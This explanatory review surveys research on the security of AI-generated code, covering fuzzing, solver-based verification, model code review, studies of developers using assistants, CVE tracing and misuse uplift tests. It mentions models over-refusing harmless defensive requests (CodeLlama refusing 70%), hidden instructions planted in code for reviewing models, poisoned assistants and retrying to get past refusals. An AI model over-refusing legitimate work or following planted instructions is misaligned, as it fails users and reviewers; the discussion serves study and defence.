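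In *SAFuzz*, Yang, Inani and colleagues (2026) tested fuzzing on Java solutions to 96 algorithm problems. They gave a Qwen model 12 versions of each problem, six of them written to steer it towards a bug. A language model wrote the test harnesses, which checked for crashes, freezes, numbers that wrapped round and different outputs from the same input. Their system, also called SAFuzz, predicts which programs are risky, skips those that look safe and spends more time on the rest. The researchers tested it on half the solutions, 336 of which had bugs.

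| Method | Buggy programs found | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests written by a language model | 48.6% | 69 minutes |
| Fuzzing with equal time for every program | 72.9% | 337 minutes |
| SAFuzz | 67.3% | 141 minutes |
| Functional tests, then SAFuzz | 79.5% | 148 minutes |

Fuzzing and functional tests worked well together because they found different bugs. A fuzzer can detect that a program freezes on a huge input but usually can't detect a wrong answer. The researchers found fewer new bugs as testing went on, and few after about 100 minutes in total.

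The figures are weak evidence about vulnerabilities in ordinary software. Many of the bugs were slow methods or wrong answers in short, self-contained programs, and half the prompts had encouraged them. A web application has logins, files and a database, which make writing a harness that reaches the dangerous code harder. A harness that ignores the program's real limits can also cause crashes that no user could cause.

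### Formal verification

Tests and fuzzing check only some of the possible inputs. Formal verification can cover all of them by reasoning about the program's structure, as Dijkstra recommended. In Dafny, a programming language designed for this, a programmer states what must be true before and after a function runs, and what stays true on every pass through a loop. A program called a solver then tries to prove that the code satisfies those conditions.

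Proving that code is correct requires someone to state the right conditions. Yang, Inani and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that this usually takes an expert, and that language models struggled to write good conditions for loops, though newer models may do better. A proof also covers only the property that someone stated. If nobody specifies that customers can't see each other's records, a fully verified program may still display them.

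A tool can also describe a flaw as a formula and have a solver look for values that make the formula true. If the solver finds some, they form a concrete example of the flaw, called a witness. If it proves that there are none, the flaw can't occur under the formula's assumptions.

*Broken by Default* (April 2026) used the Z3 solver in this way. Dominik Blain and Maxime Noiseux, who wrote the paper, have a commercial interest in its results because they founded Cobalt AI, which makes COBALT, the verifier that the study tests and recommends. They gave seven models 500 requests each, divided equally among memory allocation, integer arithmetic, authentication, cryptography and input handling. COBALT flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 samples, with rates ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o.

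Z3 found a witness for 1,055 of the findings. The others rest on pattern matching, which can raise false alarms. COBALT also uses patterns to decide what to send to Z3. When COBALT labels a program clean, it has found no suspicious pattern, which is much weaker than a proof that the program is safe.

### The overflow example

The typical flaw in the study is a single line of C.

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
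```

The code multiplies `n` by 4 to request memory for `n` four-byte integers. A 32-bit unsigned number can't exceed 2³² − 1, so a larger result wraps around, losing a multiple of 2³². COBALT uses Z3 to search for a 32-bit value of `n` that makes the product smaller than `n`. One such value is 2³⁰ + 1, for which the product wraps around to 4.

```
n                 = 2^30 + 1                = 1,073,741,825
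4 × n             = 2^32 + 4                = 4,294,967,300
in 32-bit sizes   = 4,294,967,300 − 2^32    = 4
```

The program receives 4 bytes of memory, enough for one number, and then writes more than a billion numbers starting there. The extra numbers overwrite other data, which can crash the program or let an attacker take control of it.

In C, `sizeof(int)` has the type `size_t`, which is 64 bits wide on most modern computers, so `n * sizeof(int)` is computed in 64 bits there even if `n` is a 32-bit number.

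```
in 64-bit sizes   = 4,294,967,300           (no wrap)
```

The program now requests about 4.3 gigabytes. The system either supplies all of it or refuses, and the program should check for a refusal. With 4-byte items, a 64-bit product wraps only when `n` reaches 2⁶², which no positive 32-bit `n` can do.

Z3's arithmetic is correct, but the proof assumes that the size is calculated in 32 bits. That would be true on a small device with 32-bit sizes, or in a program that stores the product in a 32-bit variable before requesting the memory. The proof also assumes that `n` can take any value. If an earlier line limits `n` to 1,000, or if no outsider can influence it, the witness can never occur.

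Blain and Noiseux ran attacks for seven findings they selected, including some on password hashing and SQL injection, and six caused real faults. Some of the flaws are therefore exploitable, but such a small, selected sample can't establish how many of the 1,055 are.

### The 97.8% that other tools missed

The study reports that six established tools missed 88 of the 90 flaws (97.8%) that the Z3 solver had proved. Those flaws came from an earlier collection of 250 samples, not the main set of 3,500.

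Only Semgrep ran on the whole collection. Bandit ran on the Python samples, Cppcheck, the Clang Static Analyzer and FlawFinder ran on the 87 samples in C, and CodeQL ran on the 90 proven cases. The study's summary reports that all six tools flagged 7.6% of the samples, but that figure covers only Semgrep and Bandit. Semgrep flagged the other two proven cases for a different risky function, so no tool detected the overflow itself.

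Two limitations keep this from being a general ranking. The test set contains only flaws that COBALT had already found, so flaws it missed couldn't count against it. Some of the 88 misses may also not be mistakes, because on a machine with 64-bit sizes, a tool may be right not to flag an ordinary allocation with a 32-bit `n`. The set also includes 22 Python programs. Ordinary Python integers don't wrap, so an overflow proof would apply to those programs only if they used fixed-size numbers, as some libraries do.

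The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a solver can calculate whether a multiplication can overflow, which tools that match patterns or follow data generally don't do. This gap in those tools is serious for software that runs on 32-bit devices.

Blain and Noiseux also returned each proven case to the model that had written it and asked for a security review. One request timed out. The models identified 70 of the other 89 cases (78.7%) as vulnerable. Rates ranged from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. But the researchers included no safe code, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%.

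### Review by a language model

Unlike a pattern rule, a language model can interpret a comment, infer what a function is for and detect a missing permission check. Several companies now sell agents that review code changes before programmers add them to a project.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had introduced a vulnerability or failed to remove one. The changes came from nine projects in C, C++ and Rust, including Firefox and the encryption software OpenSSL. Each model received the change, its description and the project's code, with no hint about the flaw. It got credit only if Claude Opus 5.5 judged that it had explained the flaw's actual cause.

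| Reviewing model | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% |

The differences among the top four are too small to rank them. Claude Opus 5.5 was also the judge, but its own score had changed by only one vulnerability when it replaced an earlier judge. It was by far the fastest, averaging 1.4 minutes per review, and each review cost $0.44 on average.

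In 68% of the misses, the agent flagged a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. For example, one change to curl, a program for transferring data, left the code pointing to memory that it had already released. All eight agents flagged the right file, but four reported a failure to release memory, which is nearly the opposite mistake, and the three GPT models described a logic error. A programmer who trusted such a report might fix something else and leave the vulnerability in place.

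Agents also found only about half the logic errors, compared with nearly three-quarters of the memory errors. Specialised review tools don't always help. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.3 points, mainly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's equivalent raised Opus 5.5's score by 7.7 points, at about ten times the cost.

### Shared blind spots

An agent that writes code can also review it, but *The End of Code Review* (2026) warns that a model may overlook the flaws it tends to write. It also points out that a malicious contributor could hide instructions in the code for the reviewing model.

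*Articulate but Wrong* (2026) tested self-review on programs that models had converted from Python 2 to Python 3. The models caught about 68% of the cases where the conversion had changed what a program did. The model that made the most errors caught all of them, while another caught none. Some models correctly explained how division differs between the two versions, but then said the program's behaviour was unchanged.

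Using several different models catches more flaws, but not all of them. In the test with 265 real changes, the eight agents together found 242 of the vulnerabilities, or 91%, but none of them found the other 23. If every flaw had been equally hard to find and the agents' mistakes had been independent, all eight would be expected to miss only about 0.05 flaws. Some flaws must be hard for every current model to find, whichever one wrote the code.

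### False alarms from model reviewers

That test couldn't measure false alarms, because the researchers didn't know every flaw in the changes. When they gave the agents repaired versions, about three-quarters of the reviews still reported a problem in a file that had held the original flaw. Some of these reports may concern other, real flaws.

Li and colleagues first counted how many of 265 known flaws in C, C++ and Java projects each tool found. They then ran the tools on current projects and estimated the share of warnings that were false.

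| Tool | Known flaws found | False warnings in C and C++ projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 74% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 62% | 9% |
| CodeQL | 14% | 86% |

The two agents found far more flaws than CodeQL. Only 2 of Codex's warnings (9%) were false alarms, but it gave just 22 in total. Codex also did most of the labelling, including for its own warnings, which may have worked in its favour, though people checked a sample. In the Java projects, 32% of even the best tool's warnings were false. The agents did worst on long files, and both missed a memory leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines.

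Models are also prone to false alarms when given a single function. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false positive rates between 15% and 46% for leading general models, and 9.7% for the specialised security model it argues for. Even 15% is higher than the 12.5% in the example with 100 programs, where precision fell to 11% once flaws were rare. On the 44 programs that Dai and colleagues checked by hand, two older models had false positive rates of nearly 50%. One flagged a program for leaking secrets into its log, though the program kept no log.

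Software maintainers have to sort through such reports. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), curl permanently closed its bug bounty program after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

Adding more model reviewers may not help. In the same study, more than 80 agents unanimously concluded that OpenSSL had a serious flaw, even though some were told to argue against it. A single test on the real software showed that the flaw didn't exist. This is a good reason to have a model suggest flaws and then confirm them by running code, as Pourleyli and colleagues did, although a failed attack doesn't rule out a flaw.

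### The methods compared

| Method | What it needs | What it catches | What it misses | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Source code and a rule for each kind of flaw | Known dangerous functions and settings | Missing checks, and flaws with no rule | No rule matched |
| Data-flow tracking | Source code and a list of sources and sinks | Outside input that reaches a dangerous operation | Flaws involving unlisted functions, and most errors in permissions or arithmetic | The tool found no path between the listed sources and sinks |
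| Security tests | A running program, hostile inputs and a way to recognise success | Flaws that the chosen attacks trigger | Attacks that nobody tried, and flaws that appear only on other systems | These attacks failed on this system |
| Fuzzing | A running program, a harness, a definition of failure and time | Crashes, freezes and memory errors on unexpected inputs | Harmful behaviour that looks normal, and code that the inputs never reach | No defined failure occurred in the time allowed |
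| Formal verification | A precise property, stated assumptions and often an expert | Any violation of that property | Properties that nobody stated, and flaws outside the assumptions | If the proof is complete, the property holds for every input under those assumptions |
| Review by a language model | Source code, preferably the whole project | Many kinds of flaw, including some that depend on a program's purpose | Flaws it misdiagnoses, and many logic errors | The model reported nothing, which is weak evidence of safety |

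## Do programmers catch the flaws, and how many reach real software?

A programmer who reads generated code before using it may catch a flaw that the automated checks missed. Researchers have tested whether people do this by giving them programming tasks with and without an AI assistant. The two best-known experiments used early versions of OpenAI's Codex model, and their results seem to conflict.

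### Two early experiments

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, about 85% of them students, up to two hours to complete five short tasks. Thirty-three could ask Codex for code and 14 could not, but everyone could search the web. The researchers then read every solution and labelled how secure it was.

| Task | Secure answers with Codex | Secure answers without |
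|---|---|---|
| Encrypting and decrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Opening files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a person to a SQL database | 36% | 50% |
| Formatting a number in C | 21% | 14% |

The database task resembles the shop's customer lookup. Codex often joined the name and the command into one string, and at least one participant copied such an answer. The paper reports that 36% of the people with Codex wrote code open to SQL injection, against 7% of those without it, a difference it calls significant. But its results table gives 21% for the group without Codex, and only that figure makes the group's percentages add up. If 3 of the 14 people in that group wrote vulnerable code, rather than 1, chance could easily explain the difference.

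The overall result is also less firm than the paper's summary suggests when it describes the code as significantly less secure. In a regression that pools the five tasks and adjusts for experience, access to Codex roughly halves the odds of a secure answer. The p-value is 0.056, which means a difference at least this large would turn up about 6% of the time if Codex had no effect. Researchers usually require less than 5% to call a result significant.

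On every task, people with Codex also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the Codex group, those who wrote insecure answers trusted the model more than those who wrote secure ones did. One participant added a missing import to Codex's code for signing messages, wrote some tests, and submitted the insecure answer once they passed.

In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C. Half the students received suggestions from a smaller Codex model. The researchers read all the submissions and tested whether the rate of severe flaws per line was more than 10% higher in the group with suggestions. They ruled that out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but narrowly failed to for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). On average, the students with suggestions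 had slightly fewer flaws per line.

The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on one or two decisions, such as which library to use, so a single bad suggestion could make an answer insecure. In the shopping list task, both groups made about two severe mistakes per function, often by failing to check a pointer. Among students who received suggestions, 63% of the flaws were in code they had written themselves. Perry and colleagues' own C task also showed no clear harm from Codex.

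The studies also measured different things. Perry and colleagues counted people with secure answers, while Sandoval and colleagues mainly counted flaws per line. Students with suggestions wrote longer programs, which lowers their rate of flaws per line. Per function, their rate of severe flaws was about 6% higher than the other group's. Both experiments also had so few participants that their results could be partly wrong.

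Both are now out of date. Codex offered short pieces of code for a person to accept or paste, and it was much weaker than current models.

### Experiments with newer models

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested 44 professional developers with GitHub Copilot, which was then running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each developer did one Java task with Copilot and another without AI. The two tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. The researchers told the developers in advance that security would be evaluated.

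Copilot helped a lot with the harder Gmail task. With it, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. But no solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, for example, nobody checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could pose as the server and read the traffic. Because there were no fully secure solutions to compare, the study can't show whether Copilot makes them more or less likely.

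Few developers noticed the flaws. After each task, they rated whether they had solved it securely, and they acknowledged a problem in only 11 of the 88 ratings. Only two developers deliberately brought up security with Copilot. One of them asked it to act as a security expert and got code that accepted any certificate. Copilot corrected the code when the developer asked it to double-check.

The largest of these experiments had results slightly in AI's favour. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues had 159 developers build a small Python web application with the free version of Google's Gemini, the paid version or no AI. The researchers checked the 138 working submissions for five flaws.

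| Share of working submissions with the flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Improper input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The last flaw lets another website make a logged-in visitor's browser send requests the visitor never intended. On average, developers avoided 1.8 of the five flaws without AI, 2.1 with free Gemini and 2.3 with paid Gemini. These differences weren't statistically significant, although the gap between paid Gemini and no AI came close (p = 0.065).

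In the 2022 experiment, people with an assistant had more SQL injection flaws in their code than people without one, but in this study they had fewer. Newer models may have learned the standard defences for passwords and database queries. Almost everyone still left out protection against request forgery.

Programming experience made a significant difference. About five extra years raised the odds of avoiding a flaw by 23%, according to the paper's regression table. Previous security experience had no significant effect.

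People may also miss deliberately planted flaws. Jost and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues with 30 professionals, in which those who used a poisoned assistant were more likely to write insecure code.

### Reviewing an agent's work

None of these experiments tested people supervising an agent that edits a whole project. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that formal research on how developers oversee agents is still lacking, so most of the evidence comes from surveys, interviews and records of real use.

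*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier work in which developers found unfamiliar agent code hard to review and sometimes took passing tests as evidence that it was correct. But most code that passed its functional tests on LSCBench was vulnerable. *Insecure by design?*, by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, cites interviews in which developers were confident they could catch flaws in AI output but were worse at it than they thought.

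People may not read much of the code. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code (code saved to the project) in 41% of cases. Agents like Claude Code asked the user a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

In open-source projects, people and AI agents can propose changes in pull requests, which maintainers accept or reject. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found review records for 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of Codex's. Someone may have reviewed the others without leaving a record, but outsiders can't tell.

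*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined AI agents' pull requests that maintainers had accepted or rejected without discussion. The maintainers' decisions didn't depend on whether a change raised or lowered the number of vulnerabilities in the project. However, 98.53% of the changes left that number the same, so the study had few cases that could show whether reviewers notice the difference.

### Is generated code worse than human code?

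People write insecure code too, so a high rate of flaws in generated code doesn't show that it is less secure than human code. Benchmarks built from human mistakes, such as LSCBench, can't show this either. Mousavi and colleagues cite a result more favourable to Copilot, but it has the same limitation. Asare and colleagues gave Copilot tasks where people had introduced a vulnerability, and Copilot repeated it in about 33% of cases. The study can't compare that rate with a typical human rate because it included only tasks that people had failed.

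A fairer comparison gives programmers and AI models the same range of tasks. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took human-written functions from more than 34,000 GitHub projects. They had three families of AI models write the same functions from the programmers' short descriptions in the code. This produced 787,562 pairs in Python, Java and C.

The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones and had about half as many branches. In Python and Java, static analysis flagged more security problems in the AI code, and more severe ones. In C, however, serious memory errors were more common in the human code.

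This comparison holds the task constant, but the programmers and the models worked under different conditions. The programmers knew the rest of the project, and other people may have reviewed and repaired their code since. Each model had only a description, and the researchers checked its first draft. On the other hand, a short function that leaves out half of what the original did gives a scanner less to flag. Semgrep, the tool that looked for security flaws, also raises many false alarms.

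The models in the main comparison are also fairly old. Improta and colleagues tried a newer one, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from their benchmark and got security alerts on about a third. They had chosen the benchmark's tasks for their tendency to produce problems, so this rate doesn't represent everyday use.

Studies of real projects disagree. *SWE-chat* reports that vibe-coded commits introduced Semgrep-detectable flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits, and 3.2 times the rate of commits that people and agents wrote together. But in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, no type of weakness was significantly more common in agents' pull requests overall than in people's. Hardcoded passwords and keys were rarer in agents' pull requests (0.9%) than in people's (2.2%), though Claude Code's rate was 3.3%.

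People may give agents different work from what they do themselves. If they ask agents for whole web applications and make small corrections by hand, the agents' commits will contain more flaws even if agents and people are equally careful. If they give agents mostly routine maintenance, the comparison will make agents look too good. Improta and colleagues fixed the task in advance, but neither of these studies did.

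### Who wrote the code?

Studies of public code also have to determine whether AI wrote it. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments with phrases such as "by ChatGPT". They analysed 7,703 files with CodeQL, which found no security weakness in 87.9% of the code. CodeQL flagged 16% to 19% of Python files, about 9% of JavaScript files and 3% to 7% of TypeScript files.

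These rates aren't evidence that generated code is mostly safe, because CodeQL misses many flaws and programmers who credit ChatGPT in a comment may be unusually careful or unusually inexperienced. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything after the comment as AI-written, although a person may have written some of it. They had no matching set of human-written files, so they couldn't tell whether AI-written or human-written code is worse. An earlier study by Fu and colleagues, cited by Mousavi and colleagues, found weaknesses in about 30% of AI-written snippets on GitHub.

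Newer agents often leave a tag in the project's history. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, attributes about 1.13 million commits to Copilot's agent and 850,000 to Claude Code. The true number for Claude Code may be higher, because the search may not have covered every sign it leaves. Other clues, such as a file of instructions for agents, are weaker. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that such a file shows that a project is ready for agents, but not that an agent wrote any particular line.

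These errors affect the comparison between AI and human code as well as the count. When a study labels untagged AI code as human, its two groups become more alike, so a real difference between them looks smaller.

### More code, more flaws

Even if generated code were no worse than human code, it could lead to more vulnerabilities by increasing the amount of code people produce. In *Lost at C*, for example, students with AI suggestions finished more functions that compiled than a group of the same size without them.

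```
without suggestions:   139 functions × 2.09 severe flaws each = 290
with suggestions:      204 functions × 2.21 severe flaws each = 451
```

The rate per function was 6% higher, but the total was 56% higher, mostly because of the 65 extra functions. Codex shouldn't be blamed for the whole increase, since the other students needed those functions too and would have made mistakes in them. But when a person builds an application that they would otherwise never have started, all of its flaws add to the total. In the Gmail task, Copilot doubled the number of developers with a working program, and every one of those programs was insecure.

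A lower rate of flaws per line may not offset the growth in published code. If agents halved the rate but people published three times as much code, the total number of flaws would rise by half.

### Tracing CVEs to AI-written code

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public list of vulnerabilities that its software has traced to AI coding tools. For each published vulnerability, the software looks for the commit that fixed it. It then searches the project's history for the commit that introduced the faulty lines and checks that commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a co-author tag or a bot's email address. Finally, a language model judges whether the commit caused the vulnerability. One listed flaw, in a program called MyTube, let a visitor become an administrator without logging in.

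Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six new cases in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. That brought the total since May 2025 to 74, with only 18 from 2025. The project's own page, whose coverage ends on 24 March 2026, lists 78 cases, 43 of them of high or critical severity.

The 78 cases came from a scan of 46,831 security advisories, but AI may have caused more than 0.2% of the vulnerabilities. The search had to start from a fix, and only 24% of the advisories had one. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, project founder Hanqing Zhao explained that the remaining cases could include AI-written code his team couldn't detect.

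The suggestions Copilot makes as a programmer types, for instance, leave no trace, and people can remove the tags that other tools add. Zhao's main example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent whose programmers relied heavily on AI. It had more than 300 security advisories, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. Zhao estimates that the real number of cases across open-source software is five to ten times the count, or roughly 400 to 700. This estimate is extrapolated from projects like OpenClaw, so it's much less certain than the count.

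The count is a lower bound only if every case on the list is correct. Vibe Security Radar warns that its language model may misclassify borderline cases. And even when a tag shows that an AI tool took part in a commit, a person may have written the faulty line. Still, so many cases leave no trace that the count is almost certainly too low.

More use of AI coding tools would raise the count even if the code stayed the same, so the rise from 6 to 35 in two months doesn't show that AI-written code became more dangerous. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code alone accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub in the previous month. Claude Code appears most often on the list, partly because it always leaves a signature.

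The monthly figures also depend on which programs people examine, because a flaw gets an advisory only after somebody looks for it. Five of the ten recent vulnerabilities shown on the project's page are in OpenClaw, so a burst of interest in one popular program can change the figures considerably.

The total number of CVEs is no better a measure. According to Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, the monthly number was already rising and began rising faster in October 2022, before AI coding tools could plausibly have been the cause.

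### The exposed Lovable databases

Flaws in generated applications may affect many people without adding much to these counts. Lovable builds web applications from plain-language descriptions. Its applications usually store their data with Supabase, a database host, and the page in a visitor's browser queries the database directly, using a key that any visitor can see. This is safe only if the database has row-level security, rules for which records each user may read or change.

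Suppose an application shows customers their past orders. The page requests only the logged-in customer's orders, so it displays the right ones whether or not the database has a rule restricting who can read them. Without that rule, the database would also give a stranger everybody's orders. A functional test that logs in and checks the page would pass with or without the rule.

Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found this flaw in a Lovable application in March 2025. A scan of 1,645 applications from Lovable's public showcase then found that 170 (about 10%) exposed data, including names and email addresses. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-48757, and according to that entry, attackers could read or write database tables without logging in.

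Lovable disputes the record, saying that each customer is responsible for protecting their own application's data. Customers may have agreed to this, but many people use such a service because they can't program, and they may never have heard of row-level security. Lovable added a security scan in April 2025, but according to Palmer, it checked only whether the rules existed, not whether they worked.

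This single CVE covers at least 170 exposed applications. The Vibe Security Radar can't trace flaws in closed-source code or flaws without a public fix, so it would normally miss applications like these.

The scan also looked for only one kind of flaw. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) used AI agents to audit vibe-coded applications for a wider range of flaws. It found 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91.0% of the applications had at least one. An equally thorough audit of small applications written by people might also find flaws in most of them, so the 91.0% is better evidence that flaws are common than that AI is to blame.

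### Could AI make software safer overall?

Software could become safer even if agents write less secure code than people do, as long as agents also find and repair enough flaws. An agent can review every change for a few cents or dollars and can recheck old code that nobody has read for years. *The End of Code Review* goes further and argues that coding agents supersede human inspection.

The best evidence for this is the test in which the top reviewing agents found about three-quarters of the vulnerabilities in real code changes. Human developers had let all of those vulnerabilities into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. A project that had used one of these agents and acted on its reports could have avoided many of them.

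After their experiment, Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to review the developers' code and improve its security. In the connection task, it corrected 13 of 14 insecure or unspecified encryption versions and added the missing check of the server's name in 42% of cases. In the Gmail task, it neither added nor mentioned the protections missing from the login process. These results are from GPT-4o, which is old now, and a current model might do better.

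The census of agent commits offers weaker support. Human bug fixes followed commits by AI agents less often than chance would predict, which would be surprising if agents were adding bugs at a high rate. However, the census attributes this to people giving agents mostly bug-fixing and maintenance work. The census also counts bugs of all kinds, and vulnerabilities can go unnoticed for years.

Repairs can add new flaws. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) scanned 675 security-related pull requests by AI agents. The scanner, Semgrep, found new weaknesses in some of them, including database queries built by joining strings. Of the 69 Copilot pull requests still awaiting a decision, 21.7% had at least one alert, although some alerts were probably false alarms.

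A rising CVE count could be a good sign, because old flaws that agents discover also get records, and their owners can then fix them. To determine the overall effect, researchers would have to follow the same projects over time, count the flaws that agents add and remove, and measure how long each one stays open to attack. The result would probably differ between projects. OpenSSL has maintainers who can check an agent's report and publish a fix, while the owner of a small Lovable application may not know that the code needs review.

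## How much does code generation help people who want harmful software?

An agent that can find a flaw in OpenSSL for its maintainers can also find it for an attacker. Attackers can use data poisoning and invented packages to reach someone else's code through a model, but they can also ask a model for help directly. Researchers call the difference this help makes "uplift". To estimate it, they have to compare what a person does with the model against what the same person could do using only search engines and ready-made tools.

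```
uplift in success = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)
```

If a model writes a harmful program that anyone could already download, the uplift is close to zero, however alarming the program is.

Even if a model doesn't raise an attacker's success rate, it may save time or money, or let one person attack more targets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) therefore looks at uplift in speed, scale and depth. If a model let an attacker try six companies in the time one used to take, with the same chance of success against each, successful attacks would rise sixfold on average. But a test of success rates would show no uplift.

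The measured effect also depends on the baseline. A government that wants to know the total effect of AI should compare people who have AI with people who don't. A company deciding whether to release a new model needs to know how much more it helps than the models already available. That difference may be much smaller than the total effect.

### Two early forecasts

OpenAI assessed the original Codex model for misuse in 2021. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex models "do not materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs, though it could write components for them. It was worse at finding vulnerabilities than even rudimentary static analysis tools.

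The conclusion applied only to models at that level, and Chen and colleagues expected it to change with stronger ones. They predicted that sufficiently capable models would excel at finding flaws that depend on a program's purpose, such as a missing permission check. They also thought a better model could help malware keep changing its code to avoid detection. They wrote that limiting how often people could use the model and monitoring for abuse would manage the threat in the near term, but might not be enough as models became more capable.

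*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI ranked Codex's risks using a method from safety engineering. Each hazard gets a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable), which together determine what the company should do. The rules for a catastrophic hazard follow.

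| Probability | Decision |
|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | Unacceptable, so stop and fix it immediately |
| Remote | Undesirable, so upper management decides whether to accept it |
| Improbable | Acceptable with management review |

One sample entry covers malicious groups using Codex to help build weapons or aerospace systems. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could manage only narrow, tightly specified tasks. With usage limits and a restriction on the code it could generate, the rating became 3E, which is less severe but still improbable. Both ratings lead to the same decision, so the controls made no practical difference. It's also hard to see why usage limits would make such a weapon less catastrophic rather than less likely.

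The hazard was acceptable mainly because Codex was weak. It struggled with problems that involved four or more related variables. The agents tested on LSCBench usually produced working code, even when they had to rebuild thousands of lines. The original reason for the "improbable" rating therefore no longer holds, although these results don't show that current agents can design weapons. Raising the rating one step, to "remote", would have sent the decision to upper management.

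In the same sample table, Khlaaf and colleagues gave accidental harm a worse rating. They rated the hazard that Codex would continue buggy code with more bugs as 2B, which means unacceptable without controls. Current agents still copy vulnerable patterns from the code around them.

### Tests of whether models comply

Many public tests measure only whether a model agrees to a harmful request. The longest-running series is Meta's CyberSecEval. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of harmful requests, reports that the first version had 1,000 requests, 100 for each of ten kinds of attacker activity. According to *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), the model answers each request three times, and software searches the answers for signs of a refusal. If it finds none, two other language models judge whether the answer would help an attacker.

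Nobody runs the code in this procedure, which is a serious limitation because an answer can count as helpful even if it doesn't work. An exploit is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks attacks on known vulnerabilities, reports that much of the AI-generated exploit code published in 2025 was fake or didn't work.

A high refusal rate can understate how much a model helps, because a person can try again. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent. Someone who makes 20 attempts then has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

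```
1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64
```

Real attempts aren't independent, and repeated ones may get the account banned, so the true chance could be much lower or higher.

Refusals also depend on the request. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) found that Meta's Llama 3 models tended to refuse more severe requests but complied more often with milder ones, such as surveying a network. Adding a separate model to filter requests and answers reduced the risk substantially. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) points out that a single refusal rate can't distinguish a model that won't write a harmful program from one that won't explain how such programs work. Some collections of test requests also state the harmful purpose while others leave it out, so their refusal rates aren't comparable.

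A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test containing only harmful requests. *CyberSecEval 2* (2024) therefore added harmless requests that sound suspicious, many of them about defence. Several models refused fewer than 15% of these, but CodeLlama-70B refused 70%.

Compliance tests can show whether one safeguard works on a fixed list of requests, but they can't measure uplift because no one in them attempts a task, either with the model or without it.

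### People with and without AI

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that RAND, a research organisation, ran for the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted simulated attacks. Half could use leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

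On the easiest of three attack sequences, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills, but the effects on completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder sequences, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first steps, which suggests that AI helped them more with starting than with finishing.

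This is weak evidence that uplift was small. If half of the participants were novices, each group had about 40 of them, and the 18-point difference would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The harder sequences were also too hard to reveal much, since a model could have helped people get much further without helping them finish.

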